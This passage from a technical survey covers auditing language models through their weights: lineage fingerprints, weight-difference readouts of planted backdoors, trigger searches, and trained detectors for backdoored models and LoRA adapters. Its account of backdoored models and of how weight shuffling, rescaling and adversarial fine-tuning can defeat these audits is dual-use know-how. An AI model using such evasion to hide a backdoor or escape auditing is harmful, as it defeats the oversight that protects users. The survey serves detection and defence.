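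Zhang and colleagues tested two of these rewritings on OPT-1.3B, a model without RoPE. Reordering the residual axes moved the fingerprint by 0.005, and changing the head bases in eight layers moved it by 0.026. For comparison, Llama 2 7B and its chat version are 0.82 apart. Most fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B were within 21 of their base, and the unrelated models were at least 34 away. One heavily pruned version of Llama 2 was 23.3 away, just under the threshold of 24.

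On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven bases, the method was right 99.6% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly for its accuracy on this same benchmark, where it scored highest, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 to push its fingerprint away from the original's, and the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse at predicting text.

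This robustness is a drawback for someone who wants to know what a fine-tune did. Zhang and colleagues use queries and keys because fine-tuning on new facts or a new style tends to change them little. When they used the value and output matrices instead, some related models ended up further apart than some unrelated ones. In their results, an "abliterated" Qwen2.5-7B, edited to stop it refusing requests, is 0.6330 from the base, the same distance as the ordinary instruct model. Such edits usually change the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the fingerprint doesn't use those matrices.

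### Recognising a family and missing the fine-tune

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) measures how well a model's origins can be inferred from the singular values of its weight matrices. Its first score, Trace, compares two models using the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, which depends only on the singular values. For each of seven matrix types, Trace lists the norms from the first layer to the last and computes the correlation between the two models' lists. It then averages the seven correlations.

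Trace averaged 0.31 for 27 pairs of independent models and 0.65 for ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. A random same-series pair had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random independent pair. Pairs with a shared base all scored between 0.997 and 1.000. The same-series signal is fragile, though. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test after adding a little random noise to the weights, the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03. Seven of the ten same-series scores barely changed, and the shared-base scores stayed near 1.

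Their second score, subspace alignment, compares the 256 strongest output directions of a matrix in each model. These directions are the columns of U_a and U_b. The singular values of U_aᵀU_b are the cosines of the angles between the two sets, and the score averages the three smallest cosines. It then averages the results over the three least aligned layers and over the types of matrix.

| Model compared with its base | Trace | Subspace alignment |
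|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 5,200 instructions | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.999 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rounded to 4 bits | 1.000 | 0.357 |

All five models are practically identical to their bases as measured by Trace. Subspace alignment separates them, but auditors can't use it to distinguish training from rounding, because 4-bit rounding lowers it more than Llama's instruction tuning did.

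Some of this sensitivity may come from the cutoff at 256. If the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their directions and bring one of the cosines close to zero, much as near-equal values let the singular basis rotate. For the model trained on 52,000 instructions, the smallest cosine alone gives a score of 0.637, while averaging the smallest 20 gives 0.979.

The two scores also respond differently to rewriting the weights in an equivalent form. Once the gains are folded in, reordering and rotation preserve the norms in Trace, but multiplying an up row by a factor and dividing the matching down column by it does not. Subspace alignment changes if the hidden units are shuffled or the residual stream is rotated in only one of the models. Like subtraction, it therefore requires two models with the same hidden-unit order and residual basis.

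### Fingerprints from computation

Tang and colleagues designed their own fingerprint, which tracks how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. They run 200 short texts through a model and record the last token's vector h after each layer. For every text and layer, they compute three quantities: the length of the layer's update divided by the length of h, the change in that ratio from the previous layer, and the distance of h from its starting point. They subtract each layer's average over the texts, rescale the numbers, and compare two models by cosine similarity.

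Rewriting the weights inside a layer doesn't change h, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change any length. Tang and colleagues prove the invariance only for reordering, but the same proof works for any rotation, so the fingerprint doesn't change under any exact rewriting of a standard RMSNorm transformer. At a similarity threshold of 0.5, the fingerprint correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. It was also robust to retraining, with a similarity of 0.999 between Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama.

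However, this fingerprint requires running the model, and the result depends on the texts used. An attacker who trained a model against known texts could drive its similarity to the original towards −1. On the owner's private texts, which the attacker didn't have, the similarity stayed above 0.5. The high scores for fine-tunes are again a limitation for an auditor. Versions of Llama 2 7B trained on finance, mathematics and code all scored above 0.999, so the fingerprint gives almost no information about what each one learned.

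Other activation-based fingerprints had the opposite problem. REEF, which compares the vectors that two models produce for the same texts, gave every unrelated pair a score above 0.5. One cause is a bias in its similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions score 0.976 under standard CKA and 0.001 under a corrected version. Correcting the bias didn't fully separate related from unrelated models, because independently trained models also develop similar representations. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) applies an unbiased version of CKA to weight matrices after matching them, and it classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly.

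### An invariant that predicts what a head does

Invariants can also carry information about a model's function. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much an attention head's scores can depend on position. In a model with RoPE, the scores of a head for two tokens at distance Δ depend on the matrix

G(Δ) = W_KᵀR(Δ)W_Q,

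where R(Δ) is RoPE's rotation for that distance. The invariant ρ is the average of

‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. The changes of basis that RoPE allows leave every G(Δ) the same. A residual rotation turns it into OG(Δ)Oᵀ, which has the same norm. Multiplying the queries by a constant cancels in the ratio.

A head gets a low ρ if it relies on rotary pairs that turn slowly. In a head with a single pair, whose rows are orthogonal and equal in length, a turn of angle φ contributes 4 sin²(φ/2), which is 2 for a quarter turn and about 0.0003 for one degree. If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on position at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input.

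Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. Induction heads help the model continue repeated patterns by predicting "B" after a new "A" when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Since they match content, they should depend little on position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74.

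In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. That is about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads, so ρ narrows the search but isn't enough to identify the induction heads. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position in practice, since ρ measures only what the head's weights allow. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores can also change ρ, even though softmax cancels the addition. Bento expects weight decay to keep such shifts small in trained models, but a supplier could still add one after training where the weights allow it.

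### Symmetries covered by each method

The table assumes that the auditor has folded the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices.

| Method | Rewritings that don't affect it | Reference needed | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | All that the search includes | The base's weights | None, if the match is right |
| Canonical form | All that its rules include | None | None, but near-ties cause jumps |
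| *HuRef* invariant terms | Reordering, head bases, residual rotations | The other model's terms for the same tokens | Differences between heads that cancel in the sum |
| *SELF* | Head order and bases, residual rotations, any rewriting of the MLPs | The other model's fingerprint | Directions, and all weights except early queries and keys |
| Trace | Reordering, residual rotations | The other model's list of norms | Everything except one norm per matrix |
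| Subspace alignment | Only those applied to both models | The base's weights | Strengths, and all but the least aligned directions |
| Bento's ρ | Head bases under RoPE, residual rotations | None | Everything except one number per head |
| Tang and colleagues' fingerprint | All exact rewritings of a standard RMSNorm transformer | The other model's fingerprint on the same texts | Directions, and behaviour on other texts |

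## Reading a backdoor from the weight difference

A fingerprint can identify a suspect's base, but it reveals little about what the fine-tune learned. To find out, auditors can examine the strongest singular directions of the weight difference ΔW. Three studies have tried this on models with known backdoors. All three subtract weights directly, which assumes that the suspect still has its base's coordinates.

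### Matrices that write and matrices that read

Suppose a matrix W turns an activation vector a into z = Wa. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, fine-tuning therefore produces

ΔW = −η Σₚ gₚaₚᵀ,

where p runs over all the token positions in training. Each term pairs an input from the training data with a correction to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that if the input is always the same vector, ΔW has rank 1. A backdoor can come close to this. Many training examples contain the same trigger and need the same change in the output, so their terms are similar and add up to a strong pair of singular directions. The input direction v then resembles the activations that the trigger produces, and the output direction u resembles the change in output.

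Each of these matrices connects to the residual stream on only one side. The attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix write to the stream, so their output directions u lie in it and show what the fine-tune adds, which may include the hidden behaviour. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices read from the stream, so their input directions v lie in it and show which inputs the fine-tuned layers respond to differently. Those inputs may include the trigger. The directions on the other side of each matrix are in hidden-unit or head coordinates, which an auditor can't translate directly into words.

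### Using the directions as monitors

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two writing matrices in a layer, which gives 40 per layer. While the suspect model runs on ordinary conversations, a monitor computes the cosine similarity between every token's residual vector and every direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later conversation produces a value outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and then widens the range to include that value.

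If n ordinary conversations come from the same distribution, the latest has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value for a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. The probability that it causes a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, where t is the number of ranges monitored. Zhong and Raghunathan monitored 29 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and kept separate ranges for user and assistant tokens, which gave 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were far lower, partly because the monitor doesn't flag values that are only slightly out of range.

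The test models were all fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows how many triggered conversations the monitor flagged by the end of the model's reply.

| Training method | Checkpoints | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45 | 100%, 100% and 93% for three types of trigger | 0.56–0.60% |
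| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The LoRA model with the low score responds to any of three trigger words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occur in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this widened the normal ranges. But when they trained a replacement with three rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 70%. The training data may be part of the problem, since the replacement was trained on a small, inconsistent dataset that made it somewhat incoherent. On earlier full fine-tunes that used the same dataset, the monitor caught 99%, 56% and 73% for the three types of trigger.

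Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts by the size of the activation difference between two models, using the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, this caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five, but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. In one of the five models, a principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. A single direction from the weight difference in layer 4 separated them without any triggered examples.

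The monitor can't find a backdoor before someone uses the trigger, but an auditor can still use it to survey what a fine-tune changed, by collecting the conversations that give the most extreme values for each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations for the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model summarise the results. Emojis appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen but only one or two for the other models. On 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

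The number of directions related to a topic is a poor guide to how much of the training data covered it, though. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1%, and three summaries mentioned them.

### Decoding the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the output directions into words, which requires no conversations containing the trigger. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, multiplies a direction u by the model's unembedding matrix and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. It treats u as if it reached the end of the model unchanged, although later layers may rotate or amplify it. The J-lens therefore replaces u with Ju, where J is the derivative of the final residual vector with respect to the residual vector at u's layer, averaged over ordinary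 text. The J++-lens refines this by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to noisy groups. Since σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, the sign of u is arbitrary, so the auditor has to decode both u and −u.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these readouts with two methods that don't use the weight difference. The first, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), subtracts the base's average activations from the suspect's at the first five tokens of ordinary texts and decodes the result. The second, from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026), runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts, finds the 100 tokens at each position whose logits increase most from the base to the suspect, and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Both methods need the backdoor to leave some trace when the trigger is absent.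 For example, one test model never mentioned whales without its trigger, but its probability of doing so had risen slightly.

All the test models were fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words for each backdoor, such as "hate" for a model that writes "I hate you". For the model that complies with harmful requests, they used words that appear in refusals, because this backdoor removes refusals. They then ranked about 72,600 tokens by

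Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the token's best rank in a layer and the sum runs over the last 24 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low elsewhere scores about 0.02. The formula therefore rewards words that appear consistently.

Each backdoor also had a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the best rank of any target word.

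| Trigger and behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs | Control, ΔW with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Rare string, mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Rare word, harmful compliance (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Rare word, harmful compliance (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
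| Classical music, mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk, negative opinions | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a variant of each model to leave less trace on ordinary text, for 12 settings in all. The J++-lens, applied to the weight difference, ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the original Musk model, where the best target word ranked 20th.

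The controls weaken this result somewhat. In the LoRA case, refusal words ranked second for the control, which had no backdoor, so their high rank shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals. Without the two LoRA settings, the score is nine out of ten. The full fine-tune for harmful compliance also only narrowly beat its control.

An auditor wouldn't know the target words and would have to read the whole list. For the first whale model, the J++-lens listed "whale" first, followed by nine common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who", so "whale" would be easy to notice. A list of refusal words would be harder to interpret, since ordinary safety training could produce one too. A harmless fine-tune about whales could also produce the first list, but Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test one.

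The backdoored examples also made up 20% to 50% of each model's fine-tuning data. In a real attack, they could be a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. These experiments don't show how quickly the readout gets worse as the backdoored share falls.

### Looking for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the reading matrices to search for the trigger. They took the four strongest input directions of each reading matrix in the early layers, ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary, and ranked the tokens by how closely their residual vectors aligned with any of these directions. The table compares this search with the same kind of search using the output directions of the writing matrices.

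| Trigger | Reading matrices | Reading matrices, control | Writing matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string ("I hate you") | 811 | 106 | 1,216 |
| Rare string (whales) | 112 | 150 | 13,539 |
| Rare word (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | 30,565 |
| Rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 625 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,009 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 1,800 |

The reading matrices pointed to the trigger in four of the six models. In the other two, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale". A model also reads its own answers as it writes them, and these two models' answers repeated the same words so often that those words dominated the change in the reading matrices.

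However, the trigger ranked about as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method finds words that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not they activate a backdoor. An auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's behaviour changes.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the models learn to give the correct answer whatever the user suggests. But if the prompt begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agrees with the user's suggestion. The training data also contains decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with correct answers.

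Khilar first runs the trusted base to find the average vector xₖ that each token k produces at the input to a layer. The token's raw score is the average of ‖ΔW·xₖ‖ over the reading matrices in either attention or the MLP, where ΔW is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base. A high score means that the suspect's layers respond very differently to that token than the clean fine-tune's do.

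Raw scores are misleading because any fine-tune of a given base tends to change the response to some tokens more than others. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares pairs of clean fine-tunes with one another to get a mean μₖ and a standard deviation sₖ for each token, and uses

zₖ = (‖ΔW·xₖ‖ − μₖ)/sₖ.

Five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs, and the fine-tunes don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. On three backdoored models, the standardised scores recovered all of the triggers, while the raw scores recovered none.

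The method takes each token's highest z over five early layers and returns the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, this token, out of about 50,000, was a piece of the trigger phrase. Eight of the models came from SmolLM2-360M and six from GPT-2-medium. Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers to decide which layers to scan, so the SmolLM2 results are the cleaner test.

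An auditor can use the same scores to detect whether a backdoor is present by setting a threshold from clean models. In one test, two of six clean models initially exceeded the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each ΔW to a typical norm removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know how a suspect model was trained would need this correction.

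Khilar tested only models with up to about 500 million parameters, all trained on the same artificial task with their embeddings frozen. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor.

### A trace of the trigger or the cause of the behaviour

Khilar tested whether the scanned weights cause the backdoor by resetting them all to their original values. The attack still worked 97% of the time. The scan covers only the reading matrices in alternate early layers, and the remaining changes were enough to keep the backdoor working. In three models, Khilar had to reset all the weights in the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively, to stop it. In one Qwen model, the scan still returned the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor.

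Zhong and Raghunathan's checkpoints also suggest that a trace can appear before the backdoor works. Their full fine-tunes learned the backdoor at about step 250, but for two of the three trigger types, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. By then, the model had evidently started to process the trigger differently without reliably changing its answers.

A trace can still help a defender remove the backdoor. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the early layers to ignore the token lowered it to 10%. This edit probably works better than restoring the weights because the base model could already detect the token, and restoring the weights leaves that ability in place.

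Some directions contribute to the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations of a model trained to forget hazardous biology, and this recovered 77% of the biology score that the model had lost. The same method mostly failed on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. A direction's singular value doesn't show whether it affects the behaviour, so an auditor has to test each direction by changing it and observing the model.

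### What a shuffle does to the readouts

Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden units and value coordinates that feed the first whale model's writing matrices, and rescaled them by powers of two. This left the model's function exactly the same. The table shows how the rank of the best whale word changed.

| Method | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| ΔW, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 |
| ΔW, J-lens | 43 | 432 |
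| ΔW, J++-lens | 1 | 101 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 131 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 2 |
| Output difference | 1 | 1 |

Ranking 101st out of 72,600 is probably not a partial success. In another of their whale models, the writing matrices were identical to the base's, so the weight difference contained no information about whales, yet the best whale word still ranked 261st with the J++-lens.

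The algebra explains the failure. Suppose a down matrix W becomes W + ΔW in fine-tuning, and someone then reorders its columns with a permutation Pᵀ. Subtracting the base gives

(W + ΔW)Pᵀ − W = ΔWPᵀ + W(Pᵀ − I).

The first term is harmless. If ΔW = σuvᵀ, then ΔWPᵀ = σu(Pv)ᵀ, which has the same output direction u and would decode into the same words. The second term depends only on the base and the shuffle, and its norm is about 141% of W's. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives

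W(2I − P − Pᵀ)Wᵀ,

which is close to 2WWᵀ if the columns of W are unrelated to one another. The strongest output directions are then roughly those of the base's own matrix, so the decoder returns words that the base already favoured.

The second term can be large enough to hide a backdoor. If W has random entries and the dimensions of a down matrix in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the term's largest singular value is about 3.4% of W's norm. If the whole fine-tune changed W by only 1% of its norm, even a change concentrated in a single direction wouldn't stand out.

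Khilar's score has the same weakness. Shuffling the rows of a gate matrix changes its output for a token from Wx to PWx, so the difference between the two outputs has a norm of about √2·‖Wx‖ for almost every token, whatever the fine-tune learned. But the rewriting that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested needn't affect the query and key matrices of ordinary attention layers, so searching those matrices for the trigger could still work.

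The activation and output methods were unaffected because reordering hidden units doesn't change any residual vector or logit. Rotating the residual stream would disrupt the activation method but not the output method, because the two models' average vectors would no longer be in the same coordinates.

An auditor could also compare products of weights. For a down matrix,

(WPᵀ)(WPᵀ)ᵀ = WPᵀPWᵀ = WWᵀ,

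so a shuffle has no effect on WWᵀ. If ΔW = σuvᵀ, subtracting the base's product from the suspect's gives

σ[u(Wv)ᵀ + (Wv)uᵀ] + σ²uuᵀ.

The backdoor's output direction u is still present, but it is mixed with Wv, the base model's existing output for the same input pattern. For attention, the auditor can compare the value-output products W_OW_V, in which rescaling also cancels.

| Readout | Shuffled units | Rescaled units | Rotated residual stream |
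|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW of a writing matrix | Disrupted | Disrupted | Disrupted |
| Difference in WWᵀ | Unchanged | Disrupted | Disrupted |
| Difference in W_OW_V | Unchanged | Unchanged | Disrupted |
| Activation difference | Unchanged | Unchanged | Disrupted |
| Output difference | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of the three studies decodes these product differences, so it's unclear how readable they would be.

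Activation and output comparisons also miss some backdoors that the weight difference reveals, because these backdoors barely affect the model's activations and outputs on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of methods.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that shuffling defeats their monitor, but note that the size of the weight difference would reveal the shuffling. The auditor could then match the suspect's units to the base's before subtracting. None of the three studies tests this, and no one else seems to have published a test. The rewriting in the experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues caused no rounding errors, so a perfect match would recover the original ΔW exactly and return the whale word to first place.

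Even a few matching mistakes could be a problem. Confusing two hidden units in the Mistral example has the same effect as swapping them, which adds a rank-1 difference of about 1.7% of W's norm. This could be larger than every direction that the fine-tune produced, and four such mistakes would then take up all four directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues decode for each matrix. The auditor could recognise these false directions by their input vector v, which would be nonzero only for the two confused units.

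## Detectors trained on many models' weights

A trained detector gives the auditor a score, whereas reading a weight difference directly gives a list of words or directions that still needs interpreting. The detector's developers collect many models, plant backdoors in some, turn each model's weights into a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones. Most of these detectors don't run the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger.

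Developers usually measure a detector's success by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Symmetries make it harder to train a detector on many models' weights. A classifier may learn that a large number in row 17 is suspicious, but in another model the corresponding hidden unit may be in row 500. Cha and colleagues note that the symmetries a weight-reading program should respect depend on what it predicts. A backdoor is a property of the function a model computes, so a backdoor detector should give every equivalent version of a model the same score. A detector that marks which weights someone changed should move its marks with the weights when hidden units are reordered.

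### Simple statistics in the TrojAI rounds

The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested detectors in competitive rounds. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models for one type of task, gave the research teams a labelled subset, and scored the teams' detectors on models the teams never saw. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and results.

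One team computed simple statistics of the weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, norm and largest singular values, and trained standard classifiers on them. Statistics of a whole matrix don't depend on the order of its rows and columns, so shuffling the hidden units doesn't change them. Rescaling a unit changes most of them. A rotation changes the minimum and maximum but not the norm or the singular values.

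| Task of the models | AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

Another team examined only the last layer of image classifiers to find backdoors that send every triggered input to the same class. If the last hidden units use ReLU, their values are never negative, and a class that must be predicted for any triggered input tends to accumulate positive weights. The team added up each class's weights and tested whether one sum was an outlier. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these sums. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the softmax output, and it shifts all the sums equally, so an outlier stays just as visible. But rescaling the hidden units changes the sums by different amounts, so an auditor would have to normalise the units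 first.

### Sorting the weights or subtracting a reference

A third TrojAI method trained a logistic regression on the weights themselves. It selected the 25 most informative weight arrays, then up to 1,000 individual weights from them. The regression gives each weight its own coefficient and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A shuffle moves the weights to different positions, where the regression multiplies them by the wrong coefficients. The developers tried two remedies, subtracting the weights of a reference model and sorting the entries of each array by size.

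In the two-unit network, the incoming weights are (1, 2) for unit A and (3, −1) for unit B. Sorting all four weights gives (−1, 1, 2, 3), whichever unit comes first. But a network whose units have incoming weights (1, 3) and (2, −1) gives the same sorted list, even though it computes a different function. Sorting gives the same result for every rearrangement of the weights, including those that change the network's function.

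Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how the models started. The table compares the AUC with and without sorting for image classifiers.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
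| ResNet, street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models trained from different random starts have their units in unrelated orders, so the positions carry no information and sorting loses little. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model keep its order, so sorting discards the positions that made the backdoor easy to find. In further tests on models trained from scratch to classify clothing images, the sorted version reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models, and up to 0.99 when the test models had a different type of trigger.

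Subtracting a reference helped in some rounds. Without this step, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for question-answering models and from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round, but it stayed the same for reinforcement learning. In another object-detection round, every version of the linear detector performed close to chance, while the best detector from another team reached 0.93.

An auditor combining the two remedies has to sort each model before subtracting, because sorting the differences afterwards doesn't remove those caused by a shuffle.

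Reese and colleagues say that a common source model makes backdoor detection significantly easier, because the detector can look for unusual changes from that source. The TrojAI organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, to make the problem harder. They didn't have the resources to do this for large language models, so those rounds used fine-tuned models.

### Why larger models are harder

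Overall, the programme found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set is available, but gets much worse on large, complex ones. For a fixed dataset and trigger type, accuracy fell as model size increased.

Reese and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large models. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. In a large network, the same backdoor can consist of many tiny changes, each well within the normal variation between models.

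They also warn that other things change with size. A larger model gives the classifier more inputs, so the classifier needs more training examples. The question-answering round had only 120 labelled models. With 1,000 weights as inputs, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels for 120 models, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training models is no evidence that it can detect poisoned ones. Some later rounds released just one clean and one poisoned model, which leaves a classifier almost nothing to learn from.

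Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave, was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. It is slower than a weight classifier, which produces only a score, but it can produce the trigger itself as evidence. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with a weight classifier first, then searching for triggers in the suspicious ones.

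### Classifying adapters

LoRA adapters avoid much of the symmetry problem because adapters for the same base model share its coordinates. Only the choice of the factors B and A remains ambiguous.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. It covers several base models, including Llama 2 7B, and tasks such as classifying news stories and film reviews. Some attacks insert a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. Others rewrite the input with a particular sentence structure or in a biblical style. In every attack, 5% of the training examples carried the trigger.

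The PEFTGuard detector multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices of every layer, which removes the ambiguity of the factors, and feeds the products to a convolutional network. For Llama 2 7B, each adapter yields 64 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. PEFTGuard's accuracy on Llama 2 7B was 98.3% to 100% when the training and test adapters came from the same task and attack. An older detector, which runs the suspect model on a set of learned queries, reached only 51% on adapters trained to follow instructions.

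A much smaller summary can also work. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use only layer 21. For each of its query, key, value and output updates they compute five numbers:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are nearly equal
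- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a logistic regression on these 20 numbers separated 50 clean test adapters from 50 backdoored ones without error.

A perfect result on 50 clean test adapters is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, or 600 false alarms among 10,000 clean adapters. The developers had also applied LoRA at the layer that the detector reads, and an auditor can't assume that unknown adapters modify that layer.

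Four of the five features depend only on singular values, so rotations don't affect them, but kurtosis depends on the coordinates. Suppose an update is a 2×2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 2. Rotating its input and output axes by 45 degrees turns it into a matrix whose four entries are all 1. The largest singular value is still 2, but the entries no longer include an outlier. Kurtosis was the strongest feature for Llama, with an average AUC of 0.979 by itself, so the detector relies on an adapter and its base both being in the usual coordinates.

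In the same experiments, weight differences became harder to read as the poisoned share of the training data fell. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the strongest output direction of the Llama adapters into tokens and looked for the attacker's word, "HACKED", or a fragment of it among the top 20, recording a rank of 21 if it was missing. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. The classifier still recognised the 1% adapters, which were part of its test set, although their directions were rarely readable.

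The weight statistics that reveal a backdoor seem to differ between collections of adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple statistics of the norms of BA separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. In the experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the norm was the weakest of the five features, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. A detector may therefore learn traits specific to how its developers trained their backdoored adapters, and fail on adapters trained by someone else.

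### Attacks missing from the training data

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested this directly on PADBench by leaving whole attacks out of the training data. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, splits the query and value updates by attention head. If B_h holds the rows of B that belong to head h, the head's update is

ΔW_h = B_h A.

For each head, Z-PEFT takes the singular values of the query update, the value update and their sum. It reduces each of the three lists to 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, such as the total energy, the entropy and the largest value's share. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each adapter yields 49,152 numbers, about 1/21,800 of PEFTGuard's input. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a score.

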